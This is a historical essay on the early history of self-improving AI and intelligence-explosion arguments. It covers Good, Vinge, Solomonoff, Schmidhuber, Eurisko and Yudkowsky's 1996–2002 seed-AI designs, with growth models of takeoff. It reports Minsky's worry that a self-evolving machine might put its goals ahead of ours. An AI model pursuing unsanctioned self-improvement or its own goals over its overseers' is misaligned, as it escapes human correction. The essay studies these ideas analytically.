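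Drexler gave the example of a sapphire block the size of a coffee mug that would draw 15 megawatts and think a million times as fast as a brain. In an hour it would do as much design work as an engineer does in 360 years. He also cited McCarthy's remark that if one human-level mind fits in a metal skull, ten thousand of them can cooperate in a building. That is one answer to the objection that Good's machine might be cleverer than any engineer and still achieve less than the whole profession.

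The loop ends when technology reaches the limits set by natural law. The machines become faster and more numerous, but Drexler didn't describe one that studies its own program and makes itself more intelligent. So his book is closer to Good's series of machines than to seed AI, even though it contains a long passage on Eurisko.

Yudkowsky knew about nanotechnology by 28 November 1996. In *Nanotechnology* (1996) he wrote to somebody who had praised it in Fortune magazine and said that technologies for enhancing intelligence were far more powerful. He could have learned about nanotechnology from Drexler's book or from many other places. It doesn't seem to have turned him towards AI. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled that a debate in 1997 or 1998 convinced him that nanotechnology might cause human extinction. He concluded that people had to develop AI first, which gave him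 a new reason to do what he had already planned.

Minsky returned to self-improving programs around the time Johnson and Drexler wrote about Eurisko. In October 1984, in the "Society of Mind" version of an epilogue to Vinge's novel *True Names*, Minsky (1984) imagined people telling computers what they wanted and leaving large, intelligent programs to write the code. He thought the greatest risk would come when people designed programs to make themselves more powerful through learning and "self-evolution". A slight accident of careless design might then lead such a machine to put its goals ahead of ours.

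In 1966 Minsky asked what a program would need in order to improve itself. In a 1984 text he wrote that people would build such a program partly out of laziness, since it would save them the effort of working out what they wanted. He didn't mention Eurisko in the 1984 text.

### Vinge's book and Vinge's essay

Yudkowsky probably read *True Names*, the novel that changed his life, in a book that didn't include Minsky's warning. The warning is in Minsky's afterword to the 1984 edition, which contained only that story. Yudkowsky quoted the foreword to Vinge (1987), *True Names ...and Other Dangers*, a collection of six pieces whose listed contents don't include the afterword.

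Yudkowsky was impressed by Vinge's sentence that human history will one day reach a singularity, beyond which "extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". He said that "Staring into the Singularity" followed a few months later. Since he announced the essay in November 1996, he must have read Vinge earlier that year, at 16 or just 17. He had grown up with *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, Ed Regis's popular book about scientists with extravagant plans for the future, and had dreamed of living as a mind inside a computer. Before that, at nine, he had read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a defence of technological progress that made him strongly distrust people who warned about its risks.

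The sentence from Vinge is about the limits of prediction, and by itself it gives no reason to expect machines to keep getting more intelligent. Vinge (1993) gave one in *Technological Singularity*, an essay he presented at a NASA symposium that March. He argued that progress would be much faster once greater-than-human intelligence was driving it, and he saw no reason why that progress shouldn't include creating still more intelligent beings in still less time.

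Vinge's essay quotes Good's argument for an intelligence explosion almost in full, including his definition of an ultraintelligent machine, the condition that the machine be docile, and the forecast that people would probably build one in the twentieth century. Vinge thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but hadn't pursued its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

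This makes Vinge's essay a likely way for Good's ideas to have reached Yudkowsky. A slightly different version appeared in the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, and Vinge allowed anyone to copy the essay for noncommercial purposes, so it could spread easily online. Yudkowsky was also likely to look for more by Vinge. But in 1998 he named a book, not the essay. A page or post from before 2001 in which he named Good would be better evidence, especially if he quoted the same lines as Vinge.

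It would still show only that he knew the argument. Vinge left out Good's theory of the brain, his cost estimates, and his 1959 remarks on learning to learn. Anyone who knew Good only through Vinge would have found a short argument about machines designing better machines, with no suggestion of how to build the first one.

Vinge didn't fill this gap. An AI project was only one of the four possible routes to superhuman intelligence he listed, and he spent much more of the essay on closer links between people and computers, which he thought might well be easier. He also described how the effort could fail if the brain had far more computing power than most researchers believed. Hardware might then stop improving before it caught up, because nobody had managed to automate the design work.

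### Solomonoff's machine researchers

Ray Solomonoff, who had taken part in the Dartmouth summer project, had already put automated design work into equations. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he set out a series of milestones for AI. One was a general theory of problem solving, which he thought might take one to 50 years. Another, which he called a critical point, was a machine that could usefully work on improving itself. Later milestones were a machine with roughly human ability in fields such as mathematics and science, then one equal to the whole computer science community, and then one many times more capable.

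Solomonoff said that Lenat had not been able to get Eurisko to devise good heuristics for itself. But Lenat himself reported that it had devised several valuable ones.

The equations cover the last two milestones. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, with the human community equal to 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and let R be the rate of spending on machine researchers. Then

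dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the first equation, the community grows faster when money buys more computing power. In the second, the price of computing power falls faster when the community is larger. Solomonoff assumed that the human community alone would halve the price of computing every four years, which makes A equal to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. Once there were as many machine researchers as human ones, the price would halve every two years.

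Combining the two equations gives

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

The c² makes this much faster than exponential growth, because a quantity that grows in proportion to its square becomes infinite at a definite date instead of doubling at regular intervals forever. Solomonoff gave the waiting time as 4.62 years if R is 1, 11.11 years if R is 0.1 and 21.51 years if R is 0.01. Solving the equation exactly gives about a tenth of a year less in each case. Cutting the budget from R = 1 to R = 0.01 therefore makes the wait less than five times as long.

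He took R = 0.1 as his main example. He guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so a scientific community of 10,000 such machines would have cost $100 billion. After forty years of falling prices, it would cost about $100 million, so $10 million would buy a tenth of a community each year.

Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally. He said infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and that his infinity depended on computing continuing to get cheaper. Past progress had needed radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he had only faith, based on past performance, that more would be discovered. He still thought growth by a factor of at least 100 in those 11 years was very likely.

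In Solomonoff's equations, the machine researchers multiply but never become more intelligent. He suggested in an afterthought that this understated the effect. Two scientists can share ideas only through talk and writing, while the parts of one large machine would have rapid access to every detail of each other. A machine ten times as large might therefore be much more than ten times as productive.

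There is no known link between this paper, which appeared in the journal *Human Systems Management*, and anything Yudkowsky wrote before 1998.

### Schmidhuber's learning about learning

Schmidhuber (1987), then a student in Munich, proposed a way to make a program improve its own method of improvement. His diploma thesis, *Evolutionary Principles in Self-Referential Learning*, started from genetic programming, in which a genetic algorithm evolves programs. A person normally writes the rules for changing and recombining these programs.

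Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed applying genetic programming to those rules as well. A second level would evolve better methods of producing programs, and a third would evolve better methods of producing those methods. He argued that no small set of algorithms could capture learning and that a learner needed many strategies suited to different situations, so he wanted the system to find them itself.

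Each added level multiplies the number of trials needed. If judging a set of rules for producing programs takes 100 trials, judging a method of producing such rules might take 100 sets of rules, or 10,000 trials, and a further level would take a million. Lenat had met a milder version of this problem when Eurisko tested new heuristics. The higher levels have to find very large improvements to be worth running, and in any actual program somebody still has to write the top level by hand.

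In slides from a talk, Schmidhuber (2017) called the thesis the first concrete design of a recursively self-improving AI and described Good's contribution as informal remarks. He was right about Good, who never said how a machine would improve its successor. His claim that the thesis came first is more doubtful, because Eurisko had already been applying heuristics to heuristics for several years. The thesis lists EURISKO as a keyword, so Schmidhuber knew of the program.

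The thesis has no known connection with Yudkowsky's early work either. But the Munich student who wrote it and Yudkowsky, then a teenager in the United States, had both heard of Eurisko, which could explain why they each went on to write about programs that improve how they improve.

### The doubling series in "Staring into the Singularity"

Yudkowsky's first essay on the subject opens by asking what happens to the growth of computing speed when AIs do the research. His answer is a series of shrinking intervals. Computing speed doubles every two years, and he assumed that this really means every two years of work by the people who design computers. Suppose AIs with human ability take over. After two years their hardware is twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one. The doubling after that takes six months, then three, and so on:

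24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 48 months

After ten doublings, the AIs would be thinking 1,024 times as fast as at the start. Less than a day and a half would remain until the end of the fourth year, when their speed would, in theory, become infinite.

The essay dates from November 1996, but this passage may be later, because the surviving copies are revisions. One of them, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, is dated 27 May 2001 and contains the opening question. In 1998 Yudkowsky said that he had got large chunks of the essay wrong, so he had a reason to change it. The passage probably goes back to 1996, since the essay is built around it, but a 2001 copy is not reliable evidence of his exact wording at 17.

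Solomonoff gave equations rather than a series of intervals, but his equations imply one. With R at 0.1, the time it takes the research community to double in size also shrinks by about half each time:

| | Solomonoff: size of the research community | Yudkowsky: speed of the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 5.3 years | 2 years |
| Second | 2.8 years | 1 year |
| Third | 1.4 years | 6 months |
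| Fourth | 0.7 years | 3 months |
| Time to infinity | 11 years | 4 years |

The two models behave alike because in both, research improves computers, and better computers do more research. Solomonoff's takes longer mainly because he assumed slower initial progress and a fairly small budget. In his model, somebody has to keep buying machines and human researchers go on contributing, while in Yudkowsky's, the AIs do all the research and get faster hardware without anyone paying for it. The similarity isn't evidence of borrowing, because anyone who models this feedback numerically is likely to get intervals that shrink in this way.

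Yudkowsky's series also assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of work. If each takes f times as much work as the one before, the total becomes 24/(1 − f/2) months, as long as f is less than 2. If f is 2, every doubling takes two years and there is no acceleration. Thorstad cites an eighteenfold fall in chip-research productivity, which gives some idea of the real value of f. Spread over about 21 doublings, that fall means each doubling took roughly 14% more research than the last. This raises the total from 48 months to about 56, so diminishing returns on this scale would hardly matter to the argument.

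A fixed delay would matter much more. If each new generation of hardware took one month to manufacture and install, however fast its designers thought, the intervals between doublings would become 25, 13, 7 and 4 months, and would never fall below one. The AIs' speed would eventually double about once a month, but there would be no date at which it became infinite.

Drexler had already considered this kind of delay in 1986. He agreed that experiments would slow automated engineering, but thought assemblers could build small pieces of apparatus in minutes and run a million experiments at once. That would greatly shorten the delay but not remove it, and someone would have to build assemblers first.

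Even if the arithmetic were right, it would apply only to speed, because the AIs in the doubling passage redesign their hardware and run the same program on it, faster each time. Vinge had distinguished faster minds from better ones three years before Yudkowsky's essay, and doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight in a thousand years. Yudkowsky was writing about changing the AI's program by September 1998, when he offered "Notes on the Design of Self-Enhancing Intelligences" as another title for *Coding a Transhuman AI*.

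## The design of a seed AI, 1998 to 2002

Yudkowsky's first design for a seed AI grew out of a comment he was writing in 1998 for the Singularity Colloquium, a discussion of Vinge's predictions. Max More had doubted there that human-level AI would quickly lead to anything far more intelligent. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised, because it was a question about how minds work and therefore had an answer. He began listing the features of a self-improving AI that would affect the answer, then realised that the list should probably be a separate page.

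That page became "Coding a Transhuman AI". Yudkowsky posted its table of contents on 7 September 1998, along with a temporary version for the Colloquium to use in case the rest took another two weeks. The finished sections covered how the AI would represent a subject, how its symbols and memory would work, how it would reason about itself and what goals it would have. He also included a long sample thought with its own table of contents.

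Three passages of the 1998 text survive as quotations in Yudkowsky's other writing: a forecast of where the AI would get stuck, a comparison with chess, and a paragraph on human vision. The announcement gives only the headings of some other sections, including "Self-swallowing compilers" and "Self-enhancement and domino enhancement", and his posts and later papers are the best guides to what he meant by them.

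Yudkowsky based his forecasts on these details. When the economist Robin Hanson asked what else his growth estimates could be based on, Yudkowsky answered that he had designed the AI and was explaining how he thought it would work.

### A sense for code

Yudkowsky called the AI Elisson. He planned to build it out of domain modules, or "domdules", each of which would handle one subject. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky explained that a domdule gives the AI four abilities:

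- **Represent.** The AI has data structures that can mirror the basic elements of the subject.
- **Notice.** Small routines label simple facts, such as similarities and causal links, and make simple changes.
- **Understand.** The AI connects these facts with goals, so that it can tell what a part is for.
- **Invent.** The AI starts with a goal and produces a design that achieves it.

A domdule for source code, for example, might store a program's instructions and notice that one of them calculates a number the program never uses. It might then work out that a certain loop is meant to sort a list, and write a better way of sorting. Ordinary compilers already store instructions and detect unused calculations, but a seed AI also needs to work out what a piece of code is for and write a better way of doing it.

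Yudkowsky called a domdule for code a "codic cortex", by analogy with the visual cortex. People don't have one and must reason their way through a program, so he compared a human programmer to a blind painter working one pixel at a time. An AI with a codic cortex would perceive the structure of machine code directly, much as people see a solid object without doing any geometry.

The comparison came from the neuroscientist David Marr's theory of how a brain or computer could turn a flat image into a model of solid objects through a series of intermediate stages. Marr called one of these stages a "2½-D" representation. In June 1999, Yudkowsky gave Marr "major kudos for pre-inventing the concept of domdules" and said the AI needed "2.5D code". Marr is one of the few people whose influence on the design Yudkowsky plainly acknowledged, although Marr's theory had nothing to do with self-improvement.

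In the same post, Yudkowsky answered a reader, Emlyn O'Regan, who had asked whether Elisson would live in a simple simulated world or start with vision and natural language. He said that an AI did need a sensory environment, but that code already gave it a richer one than any human had.

Some readers of version 2 of the page, from May 2000, took the codic cortex to be a toolkit. One, replying to Yudkowsky, proposed a library of code generators, a few gigabytes of memory for the exact behavior of the AI's development tools, and a genetic algorithm for evolving new components. These would help a programmer but aren't much like sight. In *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) insisted that the comparison with the visual cortex was exact. A codic cortex would notice small features of code, then larger ones built out of them, and leave the AI's higher-level thinking to decide what to do about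 them. It wouldn't turn goals into designs. This is narrower than the description in *The Plan to Singularity*, where the codic cortex was the whole domdule, including invention.

Another reader replied to Yudkowsky and wondered whether he was just claiming that "transhuman AI will be the easy part" once people had coded an AI by hand. The worry is fair because somebody would have to write the codic cortex first. Researchers had spent decades on vision, with working brains to study, and found that some of their algorithms matched what neurons do. No animal has a codic cortex, so nobody could check a design for one against a working brain.

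### Fast routines and slow thought

In "The AI Advantage", a section of the 1998 page, Yudkowsky discussed combining a computer's speed with human-style thinking. He imagined Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, combined with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten him in 1997. This Kasparov could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and blank out for a fraction of a second while the machine examined a million moves.

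If Kasparov and the machine were combined more closely, he wouldn't notice it. Each position he looked at would seem good or bad to him, based on a million possibilities he had never consciously considered. He could picture the dozen most plausible positions five moves ahead without first imagining the next move.

Yudkowsky expected the same thing to happen in programming. The AI could think about what a piece of code was for, as a person would, while fast routines followed the code as it ran and checked it for errors. He thought debugging would become incredibly easy.

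Yudkowsky was more careful four years later, in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. He listed the advantages of computer programs, such as speed and freedom from boredom, but warned that a real AI wouldn't necessarily have them. He said that a real AI is no more a computer program than a human is a cell. A person's cells, for example, copy billions of letters of DNA with very few errors, but the person still makes mistakes copying out a page by hand. To give the AI these advantages, its designers would have to connect its thinking to the fast routines underneath, which is much of what the 1998 design was supposed to do.

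### Dominoes

"Domino enhancement" seems to have meant that improving one ability would help the AI improve others. The 2002 paper explains how this could work. The AI's basic subsystems give it general talents, such as noticing analogies. These talents, together with experience, make it competent at particular tasks. If one of those tasks is programming, the AI can rewrite its subsystems, and the cycle begins again.

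Suppose the AI improves how it searches its memory. It then finds relevant examples faster when it works on its planning, and improves that too. With better planning, it may find a further improvement to its memory search that it missed the first time.

Yudkowsky didn't think this chain would necessarily continue. A second round of improvements doesn't guarantee a third, and if the AI has rewritten only a few small components, the second round will be small too. He also adopted AI researcher Peter Voss's point that an unusually high ability to learn or self-improve tends to raise all of a mind's other abilities. Programming was therefore more important for Elisson to master than other subjects, since any progress in it could affect everything else.

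### The compiler that compiles itself

An optimising compiler looks like the simplest possible self-improving program, because it makes programs faster and is itself a program. But in September 1998 Yudkowsky wrote that running one on itself "doesn't go to infinity". We can see why by following the steps:

1. A programmer runs the compiler on its own source code. This produces a second copy of the compiler, which does the same job in less time.
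2. The programmer runs the fast copy on the same source code.
3. An optimising compiler must not change what a program does, so the fast copy makes exactly the same decisions as the slow one. It produces another fast copy, identical to itself, and the improvement is over.

The small second gain in Yampolskiy's (2015) figures could happen if the compiler worked on its own output instead of the original source code.

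Yudkowsky thought optimisation was useful only if it freed computing power for something more intelligent. Even then, the freed power may not help much. In the 2002 paper he said that programs that search through possibilities for improvements need exponentially more computing power for each further gain. For example, if searching one step further takes ten times as much work, a program that has doubled its speed can search only about 0.3 of a step further.

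Yudkowsky made a related point in September 1999 about a self-improving program by Mike Perry. He wrote that its limited set of heuristics could make a limited set of improvements to a limited set of problems. Its new heuristics might work faster, but they couldn't improve anything in "qualitatively new ways". He thought a self-optimising compiler was still a long way from a seed AI, and named circularity, scalability and generality as three of the most important issues.

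Yudkowsky used "scalability" to mean that software should get better, not just faster, with more computing power. Deep Blue met this condition because it played better chess on better hardware. A compiler that runs on itself has circularity but not scalability, because a faster computer only makes it finish sooner. It also isn't general, because it can make only the kinds of changes its programmers thought of. A seed AI would also need to know what its code was for, or it couldn't replace one method with a completely different one that served the same purpose.

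A seed AI would also need some way of recognising a better mind. A compiler has an easy test, since the new program must do the same thing as the old one in less time. O'Regan raised the problem in a July 1999 message to Yudkowsky. An AI can't optimise itself without a definition of "optimal", and O'Regan thought the definition had to come from outside the code.

*The Plan to Singularity* offers a partial answer, in which the programmers would explain "better thinking" to Elisson as the goal of representing, predicting and manipulating reality better. That gives the AI a standard outside its own code, as O'Regan wanted, but it isn't yet a test that a program can run. An AI that rewrote its memory might predict some things better and others worse, and the change might not help until the AI had also rewritten something else. Good had run into a similar difficulty in 1958, when he wanted an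 automaton to reward itself for better ways of classifying its experiences.

### Fourteen stages

Yudkowsky designed Elisson first and worked out how to get there afterwards. In the early hours of 28 April 1999, he wrote in his notes that he might be able to map out the whole path to the Singularity. *The Plan to Singularity* sets out that path in 14 stages, with the self-optimising compiler ninth. These are the stages that show most clearly how far the program could work on itself:

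| Stage | What would be new | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Aicore One | Simplified reasoning in any subject for which people write a domdule, with at least as much self-reference as Eurisko | It couldn't rewrite itself or learn a new subject independently |
| Planetary AI Pool | AIs around the world would swap heuristics and other useful pieces | They would have no shared intelligence |
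| Self-optimising compiler | The AI could understand and optimise all its own code, down to the machine instructions | It would lack a way to create fundamentally new designs |
| Aicore Three | Domdules would learn to work together without human help, and the AI could improve parts of its own design | It might find new tricks, but not a wholly new design with a new purpose |
| Elisson | The AI would understand the reasons behind its design and invent better designs | It might need better hardware |

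The later stages depended on Flare, a programming language that Yudkowsky was planning. He thought programmers could write Aicore One in Python but would need Flare for the self-optimising compiler. Flare programs would be easy to annotate, so an AI could attach notes to a piece of code about what the code did and why. He had over half a megabyte of notes on Flare but no finished design, and he apologised for describing software that didn't exist.

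Yudkowsky expected companies to pay for much of the work. Aicore would be open-source software that helped programmers write and debug other programs, and its users would add domdules for their own purposes. This would give the AI's designers a large stock of material about code before they attempted Elisson.

He suggested that AIs might swap heuristics such as investigating cases close to extremes instead of the extreme cases themselves. Eurisko found a very similar rule while designing its Traveller fleets. He worried that the pool might produce all its easy and interesting results in the first two days and then nothing more.

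Yudkowsky thought even Aicore Three would probably not be enough. An AI that could rewrite itself would have the raw material for a rapid increase in intelligence, but it would also need a "fundamental spark of creativity". Adding this spark was the hardest part of the plan. He wrote that the programmers would add it to Elisson, but he did not explain how.

He did argue that this last step would be short. If an AI could in theory find a new design by searching every possible one, he reasoned, then a self-modifying mind that understood how searching works should be able to find new designs in practice. This doesn't follow, because hardly any possible programs do anything interesting, as McCarthy had pointed out in 1958, so a search that would succeed in theory can be hopeless in practice. The AI would need good ideas about where to look, which is roughly what people mean by creativity.

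Yudkowsky's estimates of cost and time were very rough. In November 1998, he said he could build a transhuman intelligence for the same price as another project under discussion, which Eugene Leitl estimated would cost at least about a billion dollars. Yudkowsky called this a purely intuitive figure, based on how many programmers he would need for everything in "Coding a Transhuman AI" and for how long. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he asked for about $100,000 to get started, and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years with two developers. He aimed to finish by 2010, and preferably by 2005, to stay ahead of nanotechnology.

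After the Singularity Institute was founded, Yudkowsky added a note that much of the plan was obsolete. The Institute no longer intended to create an AI industry or make the project open source. Instead, a private team would build the seed AI in three stages. He wrote that he now understood seed AI better and might need fewer resources, but he kept the old plan as a fallback.

### What Eurisko couldn't do

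Yudkowsky's best evidence for where a self-improving AI would get stuck came from Eurisko. In *Singularity Analysis* he wrote that Eurisko's "great acknowledged lack" was that it couldn't program new domains. Its heuristics could improve other heuristics, but a person had to write the basic concepts for each new subject. He concluded that an AI would stall until it understood its own architecture, because only then could it write new abilities for itself. He guessed this would be the last barrier, though he attached "no great force" to the idea.

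He was right about the new subjects, even though he wrote this more than a year before he obtained Lenat's papers. Lenat had added 146 units by hand before Eurisko could start on Traveller. But Lenat thought the program stalled because of the form of its code, which tended to grow into pieces so long that simple changes no longer produced anything sensible.

Yudkowsky's explanation covers why Eurisko couldn't move into a new subject by itself, but not why it found no powerful new heuristics for set theory, a subject Lenat had already given it. Lenat's explanation better accounts for why so many individual changes went wrong. It also suggests a smaller remedy, since an AI might be able to keep its code in short pieces without understanding its whole architecture.

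Lenat's and Yudkowsky's ideas come closest on Eurisko's attempts to modify its own control code, which always caused bugs. Lenat blamed the program's poor grasp of programming and of how learning works. Yudkowsky's codic cortex would be a way to improve a program's grasp of programming. Lenat turned to general knowledge instead, with Cyc.

Reading the papers raised Yudkowsky's opinion of Eurisko, if anything. In *The Plan to Singularity* he called it the best existing example of a seed AI and the only real attempt at designing a whole artificial mind. He found the lack of other attempts comforting, because it meant there was no long history of failure to explain. He concluded from the papers that designing a mind mainly required being willing to "grit your teeth" and write all the features the program needed.

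By 2002 Yudkowsky was asking why later programs had hardly ever reused Eurisko's self-modifying heuristics. Apparently, he wrote, even Cyc had not. It seemed to him that AI researchers had treated Eurisko as a failed hypothesis when they could have treated it as a useful tool. He guessed that they had ignored its methods because Lenat hadn't released the source code and the design was too complicated to reproduce in an afternoon. He also said that the results of AM and Eurisko were controversial and might have been mildly exaggerated, citing Ritchie and Hanna. Their criticism was of AM, so it is only indirect evidence about Eurisko.

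### General intelligence first

Version 2 of "Coding a Transhuman AI" was 180 kilobytes long, down from 210 for the unfinished original. Yudkowsky announced it by claiming that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". In *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, a notice for the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, he said the paper explained how to build a general intelligence and covered the issues specific to an AI that modifies itself. The 1998 version had grown out of a question about self-improvement, but he now put general intelligence first.

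The next version of the theory, "General Intelligence and Seed AI" (2001), kept the same order in its title. The 1998 page had covered the AI's goals in "Interim Goal Systems" and in a section rejecting Asimov's laws, the built-in rules that stop robots from harming people in Isaac Asimov's fiction. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky thought it moderately probable that a superintelligence would become certain that all goals had zero value, in which case its interim goals would collapse and it would stop acting. His long 2001 work on the AI's goals, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, instead set out to describe the design features that would make an AI benevolent.

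The 2002 paper, "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", discusses seed AI in its third and last part. Most of the paper describes a mind with five levels: code, sensory modalities (senses such as vision), concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Yudkowsky argued that earlier AI researchers had suffered from "physics envy", the search for one simple principle behind intelligence. He thought intelligence needed many specialised parts working together.

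He now called the codic cortex a "codic modality" and said more about what it would perceive. It might start with a simplified language for teaching the AI basic ideas about programs, then cover the AI's internal languages, the language its programmers had written it in, and finally the machine code.

The paper also has a new argument for letting a mind redesign itself, based on evolutionary biology. Evolution can hardly ever make two changes that are harmful separately but useful together, because the first one dies out before the second arrives. For example, the genetic code has 64 three-letter combinations but uses them for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. The code has room for more, but reassigning a combination would damage nearly everything in a complex organism unless millions of other changes happened at once. A programmer can plan such changes together, and so could an AI that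 understood its own design. Most of Eurisko's changes to its code were small and separate, so it had a similar problem to evolution.

Yudkowsky replaced the stages of *The Plan to Singularity* with several scales for describing an AI's progress. Three of them deal with self-improvement:

| | Understanding of code | Self-improvement | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The AI can speed up code without changing the method | It applies a fixed set of routines until they find nothing more | It helps no more than an ordinary optimising compiler |
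| Second | It can change a method to fit simple ideas about what the code is for | It can find more by searching, but at exponentially rising cost | It improves a few components, and programmers do nearly everything |
| Third | It can connect a simple measure of usefulness with particular algorithms, and so invent and test new ones | It can always see many possible improvements, but only the programmers can open up new kinds | It does a significant share, but progress still depends on the programmers' creativity |
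| Fourth | It can connect its code with intelligence as a whole, and add new processes that contribute to it | Its own improvements sometimes open up new kinds | It makes the same kinds of improvements as the programmers, but they are better at it |

The three scales are separate, so an AI could be further along on one than on another. An optimising compiler belongs in the first row of all three, but Yudkowsky used it to argue that an AI could be useful long before it matched its programmers. Human experts can sometimes beat a compiler on a short piece of code, but they rarely try, because a compiler can work through millions of instructions that would bore a person. A more advanced AI might do the same kind of tedious work at higher levels of design.

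Early in 2002 Yudkowsky also distinguished between an AI that deliberately changes its cognitive content, meaning what it knows and how it thinks, and one that deliberately changes its source code. The distinction is also useful for older programs. Samuel's checkers player, for example, changed the weights in a formula but never the code that used them.

In 1998 Yudkowsky guessed that understanding architecture was the point beyond which an AI would keep improving. This was one of his boldest claims that year, but he left it out of the 2002 paper, where he wrote that "we have no idea" where that point is. He still thought general intelligence was the best way to reach it, but allowed that something less might be enough, since evolution had produced human intelligence without being intelligent.

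The bibliography lists the earlier work Yudkowsky was now using, including Lenat's 1983 article on Eurisko, the 1984 paper by Lenat and Brown, Marr's book on vision, and work by the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. It also lists Vinge's 1993 essay, which Yudkowsky cited as one of several works on whether human-level AI would soon lead to something greater. That essay quotes Good's argument, so Yudkowsky had very probably read the argument by 2002.

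Yudkowsky ended the 2002 paper by saying he intended to build the AI as soon as the Institute found the money. Nobody built Elisson or any other AI to these designs. LessWrong's *Seed AI*, an encyclopedia entry last edited in 2021, reports no known seed AI. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet achieved recursively self-improving systems, but that "they could arrive before most institutions are prepared" (Der Spiegel, 2026).

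## The argument for a sudden rise in intelligence, 1998

A working Elisson might still have improved itself slowly, or stopped at about human level. Max More expected something like this. He was sure that people would one day build human-level AI, but he doubted that it would lead straight to "drastically superintelligent thinkers". He pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence, and their cognitive scientists hadn't found a way to raise it. A faster mind would still have to wait for experimental results. He thought that enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

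More wrote this for the Singularity Colloquium. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson explains that he invited 34 people, including Good, Minsky and Drexler, to comment on Vinge's idea, and that 13 did. An open discussion followed on the Extropians mailing list from 6 to 20 September 1998. Hanson's own comment opened with a shortened quotation of Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky named Hanson among the people he was answering. So Yudkowsky had very probably seen Good's argument by September 1998, though this doesn't show that he took anything from it.

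### Power, efficiency and intelligence

Yudkowsky replied to More in *Singularity Analysis* with a model of three quantities. Power is the raw computing speed available to the AI. Efficiency is how much intelligence the AI gets from a given amount of power, and it depends on how good the AI's code is. Intelligence includes the ability to improve that code.

Power and efficiency together determine intelligence, and more intelligence lets the AI make its code more efficient. Each gain in intelligence can therefore lead to another, even if the AI never gets a faster computer. Yudkowsky held power fixed for most of the argument, because he didn't expect an early seed AI to be any good at designing chips.

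Whether the process keeps going depends on how large each gain is compared with the one before. Yudkowsky said that an AI has "bottlenecked" when extra intelligence barely improves its efficiency and the gains shrink to nothing. At the "Transcend Point", each gain in intelligence improves efficiency enough to produce another gain at least as large, or large enough to keep the process going.

He gave no numbers, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose the first improvement raises an AI's intelligence by 10 points, and each later gain is r times the one before. If r is less than 1, the gains add up to 10/(1 − r) points.

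| r | First four gains | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 20 points, twice the first gain |
| 0.9 | 10, 9, 8.1, 7.29 | 100 points, ten times the first gain |
| 1 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 10, 12, 14.4, 17.28 | No limit, and each gain is larger than the last |

(These gains are points that add up, whereas Chalmers's percentages compound, so the ceilings differ from those for Good's machines.)

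An AI's r can change. Suppose the AI can only speed up its existing code at first, and stalls at 20 points because r is 0.5. If it then learns to redesign its architecture, with an initial gain of 10 points and an r of 1.2, it adds about 260 points in ten rounds. An observer would see a long stall and then a steep rise.

Yudkowsky wrote more loosely of gains large enough to keep the process going. This allows for an r slightly below 1, which can also produce a very large rise before the gains run out.

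He also suggested that a stalled AI might get past the obstacle by working more slowly and searching more widely. It could run ten times slower to get the effect of ten times as much power. But he thought this might not be enough if the AI's architecture had caused the stall.

### A stall, then a snap

In *Human AI to superhuman* (1998), an extract he posted to the Extropians list on 7 September, Yudkowsky forecast "a bottleneck followed by a sharp snap upwards". The AI would stall somewhere below human intelligence because it didn't understand its own architecture. Once it understood the architecture, it would rise quickly past human level and stop only when it was intelligent enough to build nanotechnology.

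He expected the rise to begin so early because a seed AI would combine human-style thinking with a computer's speed. With only some human abilities, it could be a better programmer than the people who wrote it. By the time it had all of them, it would be well beyond human level, so he thought it was unlikely to stop there.

The amount of computing power could change this, and Yudkowsky considered two cases. In the first, people are bad at imitating the brain, and even a crude seed AI needs a hundred times the brain's computing power. It might take up a tenth of the worldwide Internet in about 2018 and still run extremely slowly. But once it had made its code as efficient as the brain, it could maintain its old level of intelligence with only 1% of that power and use the rest to improve further.

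In the second case, human programmers write more efficient code than evolution did, and the AI reaches human level on a tenth of the brain's power. It then has little waste to remove and no spare power. It could stay at human level for years, through two or three doublings of computer power, though Yudkowsky thought ten years was the limit. In this model, better programming makes a violent rise less likely and More's pause more likely.

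Yudkowsky conceded that More "could be right" for another reason as well. All humans have roughly the same intelligence, which might be a coincidence or might reflect a universal bottleneck where minds in general get stuck. He wrote that "the same place as all the other sentients" would not be a bad guess for where AIs would suddenly halt.

Yudkowsky answered that human minds have never gone through the process he was describing. Genes wire the brain, and being cleverer doesn't give a person better wiring. On 8 September he wrote that human intelligence is "A" being optimized by "B", where B is evolution, while a seed AI is "C" being optimized by "C". He thought that even if people took control of their own genes, they would follow a very different course from C. In 2002 he recast this as the difference between weak and strong self-improvement.

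If human minds have never improved themselves in this way, we can't conclude from their record that a self-improving mind gets stuck at human level. Such a mind might still stop improving, because C can improve C with an r of 0.5. For example, an optimising compiler running on its own source code is C improving C, but it stops improving after one pass.

### Three kinds of growth

In a post of 10 September, Yudkowsky wrote the contrast as an equation. A self-improving AI progresses according to y′ = P(y), where y is its current level and y′ is the rate at which that level rises. In the other cases people had mentioned, the rate depends on something else, such as evolution or technology.

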